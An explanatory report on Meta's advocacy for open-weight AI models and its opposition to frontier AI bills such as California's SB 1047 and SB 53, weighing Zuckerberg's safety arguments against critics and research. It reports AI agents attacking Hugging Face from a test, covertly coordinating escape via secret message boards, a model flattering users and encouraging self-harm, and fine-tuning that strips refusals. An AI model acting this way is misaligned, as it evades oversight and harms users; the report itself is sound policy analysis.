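# Meta's political advocacy for open models and against AI safety regulation

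## Open-weight models, AI safety bills and Meta's place between them

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is also a large developer of AI models. From 2023 it let anyone download most of its language models, the Llama series, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly sold access to their best ones. In the same years, lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels were drafting safety rules for the most capable AI models, and some of the drafts directly affected whether a company could release such a model openly. Meta has fought many of these proposals. It argues that openly released models are safer than models that a few companies keep to themselves, and that the rules would make open release costly or impossible.

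The dispute was public by July 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published an essay praising open release together with the largest Llama model to that date. TIME discussed the essay alongside two American proposals that would have limited what Meta could release, the California bill SB 1047 and the ENFORCE Act in Congress. How much such a law can reasonably require depends on what a company can still do about a model once other people have it.

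### What a developer still controls after release

A language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets outsiders use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, run and modify.

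Meta calls its models "open source", but open-source software normally comes with its source code and a licence that permits any use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, Llama does not usually count as open source, because Meta publishes its weights and the code for running them but not the code for training them, and its licence restricts users. The report ranks access in seven steps, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, to models released with weights, data and code and no restriction on use. Llama 4 is on the fifth step.

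Every request to a closed model passes through its developer's servers, so the developer can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls once people download it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) put loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of open release, because a developer that cannot see a model in use cannot know when someone is using it to do harm. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself, so hostility to openness does not explain the finding.

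Developers also cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but existing copies remain. For the same reason, the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

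Open release weakens both kinds of safeguard. Some are outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and users who run the model themselves can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can remove these. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models in circulation have had their refusals removed this way. They hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal harder. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

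The developer must make its remaining safety decisions before release. It can give progressively larger groups access to the model and watch for problems. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data, on the theory that teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is harder than removing its refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can be up to ten times as effective as defences added after training, though it weakens some useful abilities. The evidence is mixed, however, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt at such filtering on gpt-oss did not work.

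The contrast between open and closed models is easy to overstate. People also get past the safeguards of closed models, by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The largest open-weight models take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that Tse and colleagues think the added risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Open weights also let researchers inspect a model directly, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to a language that no large company supports.

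Whether a release does more harm than good is often framed as a question of marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. This test is reasonable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release can look acceptable next to the one before it while the total risk keeps climbing. California's SB 53, the frontier AI law of 2025, contains a version of the test that partly avoids this problem. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. The other source must not be a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), so a developer cannot excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's model provides the same information.

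### Training compute, and where Llama 3.1 falls

Most of these laws apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a developer needs to know before training starts whether it is building one. Legislators have mostly settled on training compute as the measure, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies it to a list of models. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

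Llama 3.1 405B, the model Meta released with the July 2024 essay, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) gives the same figure. It is nearly four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and withdraws most of its exemptions for open-source models. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in both SB 1047 and SB 53. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

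SB 1047, the California bill Meta was fighting that summer, would not have covered the model Meta had just released. Meta still had a stake in the bill, because a successor trained with only 2.6 times as much compute would have crossed the bill's threshold. The Llama Team reported that the new model had itself used almost fifty times as much training compute as the largest Llama 2 model, which was a year old.

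Compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and it doesn't even track size very well. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only those. Trinity Large, in the *UberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but only 13 billion are active on each token, and training it took about a thirtieth of the compute. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also produce a capable model with less compute. SB 53 addresses part of the problem by counting any later fine-tuning by the developer itself, and it requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

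### The duties a frontier AI law can impose

AI safety bills use a few main tools: published safety plans, testing, audits, incident reports, liability and shutdown duties. Some of these tools affect a company that gives away its model weights much more than others do.

Having to publish a safety plan is hardly a burden on open release itself. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow one. Meta has had such a plan, its Frontier AI Framework, since February 2025, and under it Meta is not to release any model it rates high risk. SB 53 seems to have been drafted with open weights in mind, since the plan must cover security only for "unreleased" weights. A duty to protect all weights from outsiders would have effectively banned open release.

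Outside audits of whether a company has kept to its plan are much the same for developers of open-weight and closed models. If anything, outsiders can study an open-weight model more thoroughly. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, while SB 53 requires companies to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

The burdens on open and closed developers begin to differ at testing. It makes sense to test a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters in place. The developer of an open-weight model has to test what a determined outsider could turn it into, which means attacking the model, fine-tuning it for harm and measuring the result. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. But a developer can always test more harmful modifications, and it can't undo a mistake once the weights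 are released. Tse and colleagues, whose framework an open-weight developer helped to write, concede that the capability levels that trigger action before release should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer incidents, so the duty is nominally lighter for open-weight models and yields less information. AGORA's text of the law also provides for reports from the public, which may fill some of the gap.

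A harder question is who should be liable for a model that someone else has altered. An open-weight model may pass through several hands, often in several countries, before it harms anyone, and Casper and colleagues observe that this makes responsibility difficult to trace. Placing all liability on the original developer would make it answerable for what strangers do with its model, while placing none there might leave victims with nobody to sue. SB 53 mostly avoids the question. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but only for breaches of the law's own duties.

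The duty to be able to shut a model down is the only one that open release can make impossible to meet. If the duty covers every copy, no developer of an open-weight model can comply, however much it spends. The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed limited a "full shutdown" to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". The following year, a California Assembly committee proposed a milder rule for SB 53 that would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The enacted law does not include that requirement.

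### Who speaks for Meta

Zuckerberg sets Meta's position himself in long public essays. His August 2026 essay ran to 6,500 words, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was Meta's president of global affairs and its chief advocate with governments until January 2025. Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, then replaced him.

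Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, was the company's best-known voice among researchers and bluntly criticized the idea that AI threatens human survival. He often spoke for himself, so his remarks are weaker evidence of company policy than a letter or a filing. Rob Sherman, a vice president for policy and deputy chief privacy officer, has argued Meta's case on the details of AI rules. In August 2025, Brian Rice, a vice president for public policy, became the public face of Meta's election spending in California.

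### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Meta released Llama 2 with open weights and a licence that allowed most commercial use.
- December 2023: Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act the same week.
- February 2024: Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California.
- July 2024: Zuckerberg published his case for open release on the 23rd, with Llama 3.1 405B. A week later NTIA (2024), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open weights and not to restrict those of current systems.
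- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had passed the Assembly on 28 August by the record in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).
- January and February 2025: Kaplan succeeded Clegg, and Meta published its Frontier AI Framework.
- July 2025: The US Senate struck a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Zuckerberg then published a statement on "superintelligence" that acknowledged its risks, which Fortune (2025) set against his earlier advocacy.
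- August and September 2025: Meta set up super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections, to work in state races. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.
- April 2026: Meta announced Muse Spark, a closed model.
- June to August 2026: President Trump ordered a voluntary review of advanced models before release. On 10 August Zuckerberg called for fewer hurdles for American open models, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reported, and Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer.
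- By December 2026: Meta had received back part of its super PAC money, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November midterms.

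## What Meta says about AI risk and why it says openness reduces it

Meta's safety case for open release comes mainly from two texts by Mark Zuckerberg, the July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* and the August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. The letter divides harm from AI into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the model meant to cause, as when it gives bad health advice or, in what he called science-fiction scenarios, pursues some goal at humanity's expense. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to hurt people. He thought openness would help against both, but for different reasons, some much better than others.

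### Outsiders can find the flaws

Zuckerberg argues that openness reduces unintentional harm because outsiders can examine and improve an open model, and anyone who doubts Meta's safety tests can run their own. According to TIME, he credited that openness for the security of open-source software. In 2026 he made the same argument about cybersecurity, adding that users of widely deployed open systems can easily move to the latest and safest version.

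The comparison with software is only partly right, because scrutiny does a lot to prevent accidents but rather little to prevent misuse. When a researcher finds a security hole in an open-source web server, volunteers write a patch, and the server's owner has every reason to install it. A hospital whose model gives bad advice about doses has the same reason to install a fix. But someone who wants a model's help to culture a pathogen will keep the old copy or fine-tune the correction away.

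In 2024 Zuckerberg answered that Meta looks for dangerous abilities before release, partly by having people attack the model, and that it gives developers optional filters such as Llama Guard. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test attacked the hosting site Hugging Face. In 2026 Zuckerberg pointed out that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch its vulnerabilities. This is a fair example, since the attacking model was closed and in its own developer's hands, while the defenders used tools that anyone could download. It is less informative about cases where the attacker can download the stronger model too.

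### Large actors can check small ones

Zuckerberg argues that governments and large companies should usually win against criminals who misuse AI, because they have far more computers. He reasons that if everyone has a similar generation of model, whoever has more computers can run more copies for longer and get more useful thinking out of them. He took the idea from Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch less sophisticated actors who use smaller ones. In the 2026 essay he turned it into a thought experiment in which one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, everyone's systems would get harder to break into.

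Andrea Miotti, who directs the safety group Control AI, objected in TIME in 2024 that a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Extra compute doesn't clearly solve either problem. Nobody can monitor a model that someone runs at home, so a government with a thousand times the compute may not know what to use it against until the attack begins.

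To reduce AI's risks to software, Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wants AI companies to commit engineers to securing critical infrastructure, and he expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. For biology, he wants governments to control the production and distribution of harmful materials and to approve new treatments faster. He also says people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major problem, perhaps because there is no money in it.

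The answer on software is stronger than the one on biological attacks, because a patch can reach millions of machines in a day, while vaccinating a country takes much longer. But Zuckerberg says his claim about software becomes definitively true only once most code is verifiably secure, which leaves it open to doubt until then. The low historical rate of biological attacks is evidence, but it comes from a period when would-be attackers mostly lacked the expert help that a capable model might supply.

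The scheme also works only if the large actors are the good ones. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power, and that countries with weak institutions and few resources would suffer most from AI-driven attacks. On Zuckerberg's own reasoning, these victims could not check a large actor that has more compute than they do. He acknowledges hostile states, but he argued in 2024 that they would get the models whatever Meta did.

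### Closed models get stolen anyway

Zuckerberg argued that closing models would mainly keep them from startups, universities and small businesses, because rival states would steal them anyway. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop them. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B do fit on a one-terabyte thumb drive, since they take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

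Miotti responded that Zuckerberg had admitted hostile actors could steal the technology and then proposed to give it to them for free. That is a bit glib, because Zuckerberg's point was about who else loses access if models stay closed. But publishing a model's weights does spread them further than theft would. Stealing them takes a capable intelligence service, time and luck, and the thief usually keeps them private. Publishing them gives the model to everyone on the first day, including criminals who could never have broken into Meta. So the theft argument might justify releasing a model whose main danger is misuse by a rival state, but not one whose main danger is misuse by a small group with a grudge.

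Companies can also improve their security. Meta evidently thinks this is worthwhile for its own closed models, since its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) includes a section on how it secures the weights. Zuckerberg did not repeat the theft argument in his 2026 essay, but made the weaker claim that competitors copy innovations within months. He also supported export controls on chips to slow foreign developers.

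### Concentrated control is the greater danger

Concentration of power was one of several reasons Mark Zuckerberg gave for openness in 2024, and by 2026 it was his main one. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

He argues in the essay that people want different things, so a single superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, would have to put some people's values above others'. It could not be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it, and whoever controlled it would have no rival. Competing people and institutions restrain each other in markets and democracies, he says, and he would like the same for AI, with many agents that each serve their own user, built by several companies whose models have different values. In this view, the most dangerous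 thing a leading lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

Several of Zuckerberg's critics also fear concentrated AI power. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls it terrifying. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees that open-source AI matters, but he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI, similarly says that if everybody's agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's terms, Meta has distributed access but kept the power, according to an AI-assisted digest by Shimabukuro (2026).

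Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026), so people can run it without Meta's permission. But most of the distribution in Zuckerberg's plan consists of free or cheap agents for billions of people, and a company can offer those with a closed model. OpenAI already gives a very large public free access to closed models. So even if Zuckerberg is right about the balance of power, his argument doesn't yet give a reason to publish weights. Publishing them makes users independent of the provider, which is valuable, but it also frees them from the provider's safeguards, which he doesn't discuss.

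A more basic objection is that spreading AI widely doesn't help if nobody can control it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

Zuckerberg responds to concerns about control by defining alignment as an agent sharing its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He argues that people won't trust agents that act against them, so if billions of people use these agents and examine their behaviour, companies will by definition have solved alignment well enough. But people adopt many products with faults they can't see, and ordinary use may not reveal a rare, severe failure in time. His definition also makes misuse harder to deal with. An agent that fully shares the goals of someone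 planning a poisoning meets the first part of the definition, and only the legal and safety limits, which fine-tuning removes, would stop it from helping.

He takes up the harder case of AI systems that improve themselves, and here he grants a great deal. Such a system could perhaps squeeze 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, he writes, and so overpower everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. His remedy is for labs to commit the large majority of their compute to serving people. It is worth putting his own number into that remedy. Let *s* be the self-improving system's share of the world's compute. With a hundredfold advantage in efficiency, it matches everyone else combined when

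100 × *s* = 1 − *s*, or *s* ≈ 1%

A promise to give users 90% of the compute would therefore fall well short, unless the efficiency gains also reached the users' agents almost at once. Perhaps they would. He also raises the possibility that several labs might reach that point at about the same time. He admits that nobody could count on the resulting systems being benevolent.

### Rules for uses instead of models

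In his advice on biology, Zuckerberg expects governments to find it easier to control physical materials than the spread of knowledge. This is the closest he comes in either text to a common argument among opponents of frontier AI laws, that governments should regulate what people do with AI and not the models themselves.

Screening orders for dangerous materials is sensible and would help no matter who released which model, but it has no equivalent for cyberattacks, which need no special materials. Rules on how models are used work by threatening users with punishment, and someone planning mass murder has already decided to break a more serious law. Only the developer can test the model before release and decide not to publish it.

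In September 2026 Zuckerberg argued against calls for the industry to slow down in a post on X. Free Press Journal's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities* (2026) reports his argument that each lab already has its own reasons to be careful, because companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm and users will abandon agents they can't trust. This argument works better for closed models, since it is hard to say who is responsible for an altered open-weight one. Liability also has a limit, because no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. Zuckerberg also favours letting the government examine models during training, before anybody uses them.

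### Marginal risk and the evidence on open weights

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that because models learn from the public internet, the starting point for judging misuse should be whether a model helps people do more harm than a quick web search would. This is a form of the marginal-risk test. A reviewer picks a particular threat, such as a novice trying to make a toxin, and estimates the novice's chance of success with and without the model, given existing defences. If the model raises that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the marginal risk is 2 in 1,000, however alarming the model's answers look.

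Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and concluded that research at the time was insufficient to establish how large the marginal risk of open models was. That conclusion weakens confident claims on both sides, including Zuckerberg's. Comparing a model to a web search also tends to understate the risk, because a search returns documents, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions and tell a beginner what went wrong.

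OpenAI made a serious version of this comparison using altered gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice problems in hacking. The altered model did worse in both fields than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. This is decent evidence for Meta's side, although OpenAI was judging its own product and the result applies to one model from mid-2025.

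*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, examines whether an open model can keep any safeguard. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models resisted the attacks for far longer, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The models were also small, about a sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and a larger one may be able to infer more of the missing information.

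Meta's 2026 tests of its own models no longer fit its 2024 presumption that a model adds little to a web search. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, evaluators who tested this variant of Muse Spark without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and the same had been true of Muse Spark itself. This does not show that the model is dangerous. Meta judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with safeguards in place, but that rating applies to a closed chat service inside Meta AI whose safeguards work.

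### Yann LeCun's separate argument

Yann LeCun defended open release on different grounds while he was at Meta. He argued that large language models are not on a path to human-level intelligence because they lack a working understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that making them larger would not fix this. In an interview with TIME in February 2024, he also called it a fallacy that an intelligent system must want to take control. When the Wall Street Journal asked him that October whether AI would soon become powerful enough to endanger people, he called the idea "complete B.S."

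If LeCun is right, laws against runaway AI are premature, and open release adds little to that risk. But his argument is about machines taking over, so it doesn't address people misusing them. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 also counts against his claims about autonomy. Platformer reports that agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, and set them up again after OpenAI deleted them. The agents may well have lacked everything that LeCun says current models lack, but they were still dangerous to Hugging Face.

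Meta never adopted LeCun's premise as company policy. Zuckerberg's talk of science fiction in 2024 had a similar tone, but in July 2025 he said in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves. Meta now tests its models for loss of control as a separate category of risk, which suggests that it does not rule that risk out. LeCun and Zuckerberg agreed that good AI in many hands would contain bad AI, but Zuckerberg expects the AI to be far more powerful than LeCun does.

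### From open models to the balance of power

Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*. In the July 2025 statement he gave this reservation more prominence, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

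Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* (2025) reported that, on an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg denied that his thinking had particularly changed and said Meta had never released everything. But he gave three reasons for holding models back: some had become too large for most people to use, releasing them might mainly help competitors, and superintelligence brought its own dangers. His view on competitors, at least, had changed, since a year earlier he had written that releasing any one model would not give away a massive advantage.

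Meta spent the following year building models that it could keep proprietary and charge for, according to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay fits a company with both open and proprietary models. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quotes Dave Lee of Bloomberg, who thinks that Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Whatever the motive, Zuckerberg's vocabulary changed. The essay uses "balance of power" 23 times and "open source" 16 times, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026). Zuckerberg promised only that Meta would resume openly releasing some of its own models.

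 By PPC Land's count he also used "national security" eight times, and the essay's main new offer is to the government.

Zuckerberg proposes that leading labs give the US government intermediate checkpoints of new models (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and engineers to help use them. Officials could then find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He prefers this to a review that starts when training ends, because sharing checkpoints need not delay the release. The idea is useful, particularly for cybersecurity, but an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has, so a government relying on checkpoints could miss dangers. He also describes the arrangement as collaboration and gives officials no power to stop a release.

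He opposes delay because he thinks the American lead is short. He values even a two-month advantage highly and warns that any policy slowing US releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He accepts that taking more time over new risks may be safer when American labs are further ahead.

In September, Zuckerberg disclosed that Meta had delayed Muse by several months for safety and security work, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He presented this as proof that labs can act without waiting for one another. A pause by one company, while other American labs carry on, is different from a rule that delays all of them. Still, Meta was able to delay for several months in what he calls probably the most competitive industry in history. Not everyone at Meta shares his view of the pace of AI development.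 Dawn Song, its vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who asked the US government in July 2026 for a framework to slow development, according to Platformer.

By October 2026 Meta was releasing Muse Spark Open while keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. TechCentral.ie reported that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, said it generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta therefore no longer applies its 2024 claim, that open models are safer, to its own most advanced models. This doesn't contradict the essay outright, because a lab can sell access to a closed model without keeping it for itself.

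### The dangers Meta grants, disputes and leaves out

Meta acknowledges that people may misuse AI for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* lists such outcomes from the company's 2025 safety policy, including the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Zuckerberg also accepts that governments could use AI for tyranny and surveillance, and that a self-improving system could become more powerful than everyone else combined.

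He mostly disputes the remedy. He rejects the idea that a few careful developers can build one benevolent system, and he thinks that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads to centralization. He doubts that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. He is unsure how likely a biological attack is and would change course if harmful examples appeared. Adam Thierer, whose *National Review* piece is also quoted in *The Week*, defends this general approach of allowing experiments and dealing with problems as they arise.

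That approach works only if early problems are small enough to learn from, and Platformer observes that Zuckerberg never explains how it would handle an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. The developer must also be able to fix or withdraw a model once problems appear. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay doesn't mention that Meta cannot recall published weights or that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. If the first harm came from an open-weight model, Meta could withhold its next model, but the harmful one would stay in circulation.

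## The fight over California's SB 1047

Meta first publicly opposed a state AI bill on 25 June 2024, when Meta's Rob Sherman wrote to lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom's staff that SB 1047 "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill that February, and the state Senate had already passed it by 32 votes to 1. Until Sherman's letter, Meta and Google had mostly let trade groups such as TechNet speak for them, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024).

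Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, among others. Sherman wrote five days after the 20 June version, and some of his complaints fit that text much better than the one that reached Newsom.

### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold with the approval of a nine-member board, which had one seat reserved for the "open-source community". The agency could not have changed the $100 million threshold, so cheaper models would have stayed outside the law even if they proved dangerous.

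The duties all concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime for a person, and other harms of comparable severity.

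The bill did not count harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find outside a covered model. This exclusion is close to the web-search comparison in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter. The 5 June text had gone further and excluded any harm that would not be significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that this was too generous because the law might not cover a stabbing spree by a robot whose maker could just as easily have used a knife.

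The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for unreasonable risks of critical harm, clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to explain how the tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

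Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. After release, it had to review its procedures every year, hire an independent auditor (from 2026), and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign an annual statement of compliance.

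Employees and contractors could report violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner without retaliation. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law or the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Meta, Google and Microsoft said little about these protections in their lengthy letters to lawmakers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

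Only the state could sue under the bill. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $200 million in training compute, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one, which Meta could easily have paid. Damages, including punitive damages, had no such cap, and a court could also order the developer to stop the violation.

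### Testing without agreed standards

Sherman objected that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill envisioned, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

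The 20 June text gave him some grounds. It required the developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to identify specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance. A senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which would have been difficult because there was no agreed standard for sufficient tests. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before release.

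An earlier draft of the bill let developers claim an exemption for harmless models but required them to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the committee removed the exemption in June. The June text already specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that nobody could prove a program totally safe, but the bill did not require such proof.

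In August, Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with a duty to take reasonable care and dropped the perjury penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. Courts routinely apply it to new technologies, usually by asking what a careful company would have done with the knowledge it had. Under the final bill, courts would also consider how well the developer had investigated the risks and how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Developers only had to "consider" guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and similar bodies.

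This met most of the objection, though opponents disagreed. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024), led by Zoe Lofgren of California, had raised the same problem on 7 August. In a letter written after the amendments, they still called the necessary standards and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped". Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Newsom on 30 August that standards to measure the risks did not exist. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that it did not make NIST guidance mandatory, that NIST had published detailed recommendations in July, and that many leading labs had already promised the White House they would do this sort of testing.

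Meta was one of those labs, and in July 2024 Zuckerberg also cited its testing for dangerous abilities as a reason to trust its open models. If those tests were good enough to justify releasing a model, they could at least have been a start on what the bill required. Sherman was right that the science was immature and that an honest company could not have known in advance exactly how much testing a court would want. That uncertainty justifies a flexible standard, which the August text had, but it is a rather weak reason for having no duty to test.

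### Who answers for a modified model

Sherman's better argument was that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent. Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* quotes his phrase "disproportionate obligations on model developers" and explains that Meta feared being held responsible for how others used its technology.

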